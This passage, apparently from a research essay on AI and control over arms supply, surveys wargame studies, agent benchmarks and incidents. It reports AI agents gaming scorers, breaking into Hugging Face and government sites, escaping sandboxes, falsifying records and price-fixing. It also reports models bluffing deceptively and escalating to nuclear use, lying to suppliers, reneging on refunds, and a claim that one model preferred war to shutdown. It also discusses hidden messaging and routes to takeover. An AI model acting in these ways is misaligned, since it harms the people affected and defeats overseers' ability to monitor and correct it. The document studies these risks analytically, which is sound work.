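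Step 4 holds to a limited degree inside NATO, where several countries use Maven and some would struggle to replace it, but it does not hold between enemies. The smuggled Starlink terminals show that one company can end up serving both sides of a war, but Russia could use the service only while SpaceX failed to block it, and Russia had other ways to communicate. An exercise in which NATO forces had to fight for a month without Maven would test their dependence on it better than counting its customers.

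## Simulated crises with AI decision-makers

If governments rely on AI in a crisis, the outcome may depend on what the AI recommends. No government has publicly let a language model decide whether to fight, so researchers study simulated crises in which models act as national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes one of the most discussed of these experiments, which Payne ran at King's College London.

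### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, making 21 in all. In each game, the two players led fictional superpowers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

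Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it meant to do. It then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the game replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move knew this was an accident.

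At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, for example by announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and both sides did so in 95% of games. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and threats to destroy cities, or worse, in 76%. In the only game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond signals.

The figure for tactical use may be somewhat too high. It includes every move at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, but two of the higher moves are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and no strike followed, the true share would still be 81%.

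| Model | Reached tactical use or higher | Reached threats to cities or higher | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

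GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it seldom went beyond nuclear signals and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used a nuclear weapon in every game. In one of these games, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win everything, and GPT-5.2, which was behind, used a nuclear weapon on the last turn. A government that tested an AI adviser only in crises without a time limit might therefore overestimate how cautious it is.

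None of the models ever made even a symbolic concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any of them took, in about 7% of moves, was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

### What the models wrote about bluffing

The models also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, much of it about whether to trust each other. Gemini wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Claude used deception more selectively, doing what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low. Once it moved towards nuclear weapons, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt even though they could see its record.

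GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it did, and Gemini began to discount its threats. Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear attack but launched only a conventional one. Gemini predicted another conventional attack on the next turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 had planned this or had just run out of time.

Deterrence theory suggests that two sides should be careful if they believe each other's threats. In Payne's game, however, two copies of Claude that found each other credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. GPT-5.2 was also credible, but opponents believed that it would hold back, so they attacked it.

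To play several governments off against each other, an AI would need to build trust and know when to break it. These results give some evidence that AI could acquire those skills. But Payne's design separates announcements from actions, which encourages models to bluff. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what produced its choice. Payne had the models write their assessments before deciding, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

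### How the rules may cause escalation

Payne's scoring favours aggression. Each turn, the side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins. A threat against cities has its full effect only if someone has already used a nuclear weapon. Some briefings also strongly encourage aggression, and one warns the leader that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". A model that did well at this game might therefore not be unusually warlike.

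League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game that turned out very differently. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The states held some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side received the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

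League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered. If goals are the cause, that is only partly reassuring, because a government that asked an AI for advice during a war would nearly always give it a goal, and "settle this on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one.

Another possible cause is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the famous books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, so a model learns from the public statements. This explanation is compatible with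 League and Dawson's, since a model might draw on these strategies only once it has something to win.

Other simulations have produced much less escalation. In Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical problems could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which models used nuclear weapons, but usually in a limited way. Most of those games ended in a stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

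It is also hard to know whether a model treats a simulated crisis as real. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest between two invented countries over a resource called "oranium". Several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Such games are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would refuse in a real crisis. A military might also order a version that refuses less often.

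### Eight countries run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already tried a game with more countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Language models played eight nations, each with its own history and aims, for 14 simulated days. Every day they could send private messages and choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then generated a description of the results for them.

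The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated in some form, most of them even when the game began in peace. The nations tended to build up arms against one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict.

These models are now several generations old, and later experiments have used newer ones, put different models against each other, let them say one thing and do another, and asked the same question many times. But Payne's game went back to two countries, and he left crises with more participants to future work.

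Rivera and colleagues' design comes closer to step 4, dependence across several states, because one model ran all eight countries at once. The copies armed against each other instead of uniting. In Payne's games, Claude was no more peaceful when it played against a copy of itself. This is only weak evidence against the idea that copies of an AI will automatically cooperate, because each copy had instructions to act for its own country. Copies with a goal of their own, or a secret loyalty to the same person, might behave very differently.

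### Models and human experts in the same game

People escalate in wargames too. Proud Prophet, an American game in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the shock helped turn US policy away from the belief that anyone could control nuclear escalation. Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules.

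*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. The teams first set rules for an American carrier group facing a crowd of Chinese militia boats. Then a new AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with one model writing the discussion and decisions of a whole team.

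GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon to find targets, and after the accident all three were more likely to increase weapons production.

The president's priorities were to protect American lives, then to limit damage to the ships, and then to avoid escalation. Adding these priorities to the briefing unexpectedly made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese boats more often, perhaps because it gave so much weight to the first. Telling the models that a team consisted of pacifists, or of "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference. An army that used such a model to predict how a particular enemy leader would react might therefore get only the response of an average leader.

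### Which country asks, and how

Some researchers use thousands of separate questions instead of games, which makes it easier to change one detail at a time. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, developed two such tests with the company Scale AI. The earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models differed most in how readily they recommended escalation or intervention. They often recommended less of both to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

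The newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to questions about nuclear weapons. In the questions about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or strike least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state was North Korea. Three of them did so more often when the question added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

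These rates look much lower than Payne's, but each side has many chances to escalate during a game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If two players each independently chose a nuclear threat or strike on 10% of turns, about 97% of 16-turn games would contain at least one. The highest rate of actual nuclear use in the CSIS test was 1.9%, for Gemini, and at that rate only 46% of such games would include nuclear use. The length of the games could therefore explain most of the nuclear threats in Payne's study, but the rules and briefings probably account for much of the nuclear use.

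The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for just 43% of the questions about escalation. A minister who asks the same question twice may therefore get different advice. This would also help anyone trying to manipulate the advice, since one strange recommendation would not prove that something was wrong.

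A small, informal test suggests what might happen if two enemies consulted the same model. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck 10 times out of 12 when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States in the same situation. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

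If Washington and Beijing had both relied on Sonnet 5.5, it would have favoured one side in the conflict, probably without anyone intending it. A supplier could presumably train a model to do this deliberately. The two governments would have difficulty noticing, because each would see only the advice it received.

### Alliances and the game of Diplomacy

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated a dispute between allies over American attempts to gain control of Greenland. Eight AI models took turns playing six roles (the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada) in 3,604 games. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the instructions stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell almost to its normal level, at least in the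 English-language games.

This is one of the clearer signs that instructions can restrain a model. It also means someone who can edit an AI adviser's instructions can make the adviser more aggressive without retraining it. The language of a question may have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues cite the "oranium" experiment, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

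The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of Adl and Williams's games. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 was the most successful at this, using a five-round plan that worked entirely through Denmark. A model can sometimes gain territory by patient diplomacy, although here it was playing a country that already wanted Greenland.

The board game Diplomacy has more independent players. Seven European powers compete for territory, and success depends heavily on negotiation because none can get far without allies. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), players negotiate in private and don't have to keep their promises. Meta introduced two AI players in 2022, Cicero for the full game and Diplodocus for a version without communication. Cicero played about as well as people do, but it relied on a separate planning system to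 choose its moves, so its success is weak evidence of what a language model can do alone.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes games between ordinary language models. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and told Italy, which a weaker model controlled, to pull its armies back from the border. Italy did everything it had agreed to, and France invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi-K2 was the weaker party. It played Turkey and gave in to demands from OpenAI's o3, which played Russia and eliminated Turkey within about two years of game time.

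If these two games are typical, a more capable model can use threats and promises to get a weaker one to disarm. That would matter if a small country's AI had to negotiate with a great power's. But players win Diplomacy by taking territory, so breaking promises is part of playing well, and even the strongest model commanded only one country. A game closer to the full claim would include a player who commanded no army but supplied ammunition to all seven countries.

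### Bad advice and the pursuit of power

Most of these studies are about whether an AI adviser would make a crisis worse. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could do so without having aims of their own, because they speed up escalation, reinforce human blind spots and overload leaders with information. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 was a mild example. In most of the simulations, however, no human leader could reject the AI's choice. The danger from an aggressive adviser depends partly on how often people follow its advice, which the experiments do not measure.

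The simulations provide even less evidence about whether an AI would use crises to gain power for itself. In Payne's games, Claude threatened cities to win territory for the country it led, but would have gained no power itself. Fitoussi says that Grok, xAI's model, would rather drag its country into a war than be switched off. That is closer to the question, but it comes from a single informal test of a choice that Fitoussi devised. Tests of whether AI agents take unauthorised actions are more relevant.

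Restraint in a wargame would not rule out that an AI is seeking power, because such an AI might give calm and excellent advice to win trust, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that wargames can expose an AI system's failures but cannot show that it is safe to use.

No published experiment appears to test control over arms supply, and none of the games described here includes an AI mediator. In a fairly simple test, several states at war could buy all their ammunition from one AI supplier, which could also offer to mediate between them. Games in which the supplier is told only to fill orders fairly would show whether a model starts to exploit its position without prompting. Games in which it is also given a private goal, such as making the buyers as dependent as possible, would show how well it could exploit that position and how long the buyers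 took to notice.

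## Whether AI agents can and would act on their own

There is no experiment on arms supply itself, so the best evidence comes from agents that write software, run small shops and attack computer networks. This evidence is relevant to step 1 (acting over a long period with little direction) and step 5 (using a position for the agent's own ends).

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons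 of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour figure is how long the tasks would take a person, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. The agent may finish in far less time, and it fails half the time. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and the figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. An agent can often run its code, see that it fails and try again, but a buyer of artillery shells cannot sign several shipping contracts to find out which one works.

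The exact time horizon is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

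Agents do worse when nobody can easily check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging whether a supplier is trustworthy, or whether a minister means what he says, is probably closer to these tasks than to fixing a computer program.

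Results from ordinary work are lower too. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark.

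Long projects also need much higher reliability than 50%. Suppose that managing an army's ammunition for six months takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, or about 37 tasks of 27 hours each. If a single failure ruined the project, an agent would need about a 98% chance of success on each task to have an even chance of finishing. Real supply work can survive some failures, because a manager can reorder a lost shipment, but only once somebody notices the loss.

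### Agents that run a business

Running a shop resembles arms supply more than programming does, since the agent has to order stock, set prices and deal with people who want its money. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The company's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent chose the products and wrote to suppliers, while people filled the shelves. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to staff who talked it into them, and lost roughly a fifth of its starting money. A second trial later that year, with newer models and better tools, was mostly profitable, although staff could still talk the agent into bad ideas.

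Simulations allow longer tests. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee. The best model made more money on average than a human tester, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. An agent might misread a delivery date, conclude that its stock was missing and never recover. One agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

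Newer models do much better. Andon Labs, which built the simulation, reports in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a later version of it. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so this dishonesty served a goal that people had given it.

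These results are decent evidence that AI can manage a simple trading business with very little direction. But the office shop lost money largely because friendly colleagues found it easy to exploit. An AI buying arms would deal with people who have much more to gain by cheating it, and some of them may work for the enemy.

### An attack on a protected network

An AI that was not given control of weapons supply might try to break into the computers that manage it. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026),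 the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one.

AISI had given this network better security than its earlier ones and had not planted a way in. Until April, no model had finished an easier network, which does have a planted way in. AISI estimates that the 32 steps of that attack would take people 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

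The new test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. But the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this network required.

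Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the most difficult category.

The test had no defenders, which matters most for the claim about weapons. If an agent needs 15 hours inside a military network, a watchful security team has that long to spot it and disconnect machines. A successful intruder would still face the guarded, offline equipment Steckler describes, although it might not need to touch that equipment if it could misdirect the fuel and spare parts. The test also shows only what the models could do when the institute asked them to attack.

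### Agents that went beyond their permissions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the records, and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

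OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and within a week they had sent one another over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject those answers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn more about this scorer and how to fool it.

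Hundreds of agents organised an impressive operation over several days to get around a scorer that they believed read their records. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. This fits METR's finding that agents are weaker at judgement than at technical work.

Other intrusions came to light in September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI admitted some of its agents had got into the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

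These delays are evidence for step 6, the failure to notice or regain control in time, because the company that ran the agents should have been in the best position to notice. But the company was also able to stop them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a model gained limited internet access on 20 September. An army that depended on such a model during a war might not be able to do without it for eleven days.

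Anthropic has also reported cases in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In 5 of them, the agent could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents in that collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs. The Hugging Face agents came closer. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records they had falsified, although the falsifications that investigators found were obvious, small-scale trials.

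### A task or power

Most of what the Hugging Face agents did makes sense as an attempt to pass a test. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. Greenblatt writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face when the intrusion turned up no connection to its own task. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep that access.

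Other behaviour is harder to explain this way. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and pressured others to do the same. They often tried to make the group more capable when this did nothing for their own tasks. One possible reason, which Wijk and colleagues mention, is that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. But the investigators had agreed not to study how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

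In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the attack seemed more than halfway from the cheating that developers had reported six months earlier to a "full-blown AI takeover". In August 2026 Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. A reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description of a system that was trying very hard to complete its task.

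METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its study of whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could and would act on their own. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates without people knowing about it, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interprets this as agents pursuing their own goals, such as getting more computing power. But Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR did not think the agents could take over, because they lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to survive a serious investigation.

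Agents that acquire computing power to finish a task may behave for a while just like agents that acquire it for its own sake. The difference should appear when the task ends or the extra access stops being useful. The Hugging Face case provides only a little evidence, because many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Something outside the group probably shut them down.

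In arms supply, the task might never end. An agent that a government told to keep its brigades stocked with shells could have a permanent reason to hoard ammunition, exaggerate shortages and mislead auditors who wanted to cut its budget. This would be a serious problem and would satisfy part of step 5, but it would fall far short of a plan to disarm several governments, which requires a goal that extends beyond any one customer's orders.

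### Sandbox tests

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain its models, and measured how often they used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

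A fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that a developer can greatly reduce this behaviour once it knows what to measure. Even at 3.1%, an agent that handled 1,000 military jobs with the same temptation would overstep in about 31 of them.

Some of the improvement may come from models that behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate British government test, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test nearly everywhere might also behave well nearly everywhere, but a defence ministry needs to know what it would do when it was sure that nobody was testing it. A low rate of misbehaviour in a sandbox is also very weak evidence about whether a model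 has a hidden loyalty that stays inactive until a particular crisis.

### Cooperation between separate systems

The Hugging Face incident is also the best evidence that agents can cooperate without permission. On the day the attack grew, 533 agents were active on their message board, and over 90% of them joined the attack. That rate applies only to agents that had already found the board, usually after receiving an impossible task, not to the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes its reasoning, which called another agent's actions "malicious".

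The agents divided up the work, assigned one another jobs and developed rules for sharing equipment. They also got into conflicts and had trouble with impersonation. About 95% of them were copies of one research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so two models worked together, but both came from the same company and had similar tasks. Rival governments' systems, by contrast, would start with opposing instructions. In the war games, copies of one model armed against and fought each other when each represented a different country.

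Agents meant to compete sometimes collude. According to Andon Labs, in a version of the vending machine simulation with several competing businesses, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to fix prices, at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water, without anyone suggesting it. However, price fixing benefited every business immediately, whereas AIs conspiring across a border would have to trust each other for months before either gained anything.

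Secret communication would be another obstacle. Shulman suggested that AIs could hide messages in ordinary text. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested whether models could hide short messages from an AI monitor. They failed under normal conditions but could succeed with extra help, such as a chance to agree on a code beforehand. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones may be much better at hiding messages. The Hugging Face agents made little effort to hide their messages from people, and investigators could read most of them afterwards.

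### From computers to arms supply

The experiments and incidents differ from arms supply in ways that mostly make the agents' work easier.

| | Tests and incidents | Supplying an army |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually hours or days | Months or years |
| Feedback | Often immediate | A faulty shell may only come to light in battle |
| Partners | Other AI agents, or a few friendly people | Factories, banks, shipping companies and officials |
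| Opposition | Usually nobody watching closely | Auditors, competitors and enemy spies |
| Cost of another attempt | A few hundred dollars | A lost shipment, or a lost contract |

The last difference, and perhaps the largest, is that failed attempts would matter more. Hundreds of Hugging Face agents could try different approaches at once, and it hardly mattered if most failed. An agent that forged an export licence would have to get it right the first time, because a customs officer who spotted the forgery could alert everyone else. Money would also be a problem. An agent can rent computing power fairly cheaply, but an explosives manufacturer wants a deposit, a signed contract and a buyer it can sue.

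Some of this work already happens on computers. If a government officially hired an agent to do it, the agent would receive the budget and contacts with the job and would not need to forge anything. On present evidence, such an agent could handle many individual orders well, but might make an expensive mistake within weeks if nobody checked its work.

Human partners would help even more. An executive or a head of state can open bank accounts, sign contracts and visit factories. They can also correct an agent that misunderstands its situation, as the Hugging Face agents misunderstood theirs. The agents' poor judgement therefore casts more doubt on whether AI will soon gain control over arms supply by itself than on whether a few people could gain it with AI's help.

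## Forecasts, surveys and how to combine the probabilities

A few people have tried to estimate how likely a small group is to take power with AI's help. The most detailed recent attempt is *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in late November 2026 by an author who writes as nonplus. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

### What the 23% covers

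The estimate is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arriving this century and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The second condition excludes the version of the claim in which AI takes over to pursue its own goals.

The overall chance of this happening is the 23% multiplied by the chance that both conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and that developers then have a 60% chance of aligning it. The overall chance would then be 11%. In another 32% of cases, superintelligence arrives but developers fail to align it. An AI takeover would most likely happen in those cases, which nonplus leaves out.

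Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in.

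The 8% figure comes closest to the case of a company that gains power by supplying armies, but it covers every way a company leader might take control. An autocracy that overtook the democracies would not need to sell them weapons. On these assumptions, the chance that a small group takes power through weapons and crises in several countries is therefore probably well below 23%.

These figures have wide ranges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help an author keep estimates consistent, but it can't correct inaccurate ones.

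Other personal estimates are quite different. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, gives a more than 50% chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default, though its author expects to be wrong in specific ways. An autocracy could have far more than 25 rulers, so differing definitions may explain part of the gap. *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, from the European Center for Populism Studies, reports that Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gives around a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid advances in AI, within five years. An intelligence explosion would make a coup easier, but it is much more likely than a coup.

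### What the surveys ask

Surveys don't appear to have covered whether AI will gain control over arms supply. The closest questions are about catastrophes, military accidents and the decline of democracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on geopolitical questions), conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant then.

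An AI takeover or an engineered disease could cause such a catastrophe, but a permanent tyranny that killed few people would not count. Some of the forecasters also thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before deaths reached 10%. In effect, they doubted step 6, the failure to notice or regain control in time.

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. A repeat of the strike on the school in Minab would easily pass the threshold for deaths, but it might count only if people blamed the AI rather than the officers who approved the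 target.

The question closest to an AI-enabled coup was about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which rates countries' political systems, classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by 2040. This isn't an estimate of AI-enabled coups, because it includes countries that become authoritarian through ordinary methods, such as a ruler jailing opponents. It also excludes cases where only one of the eight becomes authoritarian, even if that country is the United States.

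The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecast. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

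The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives figures that look more alarming. In late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds, and could revise their answers after seeing their colleagues' reasons. They gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. Two of these, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "power centralization", stayed above 10% even with sensible, cost-effective safeguards. Experts also named these two most often among their top three concerns, at 26.8% and 23.5%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

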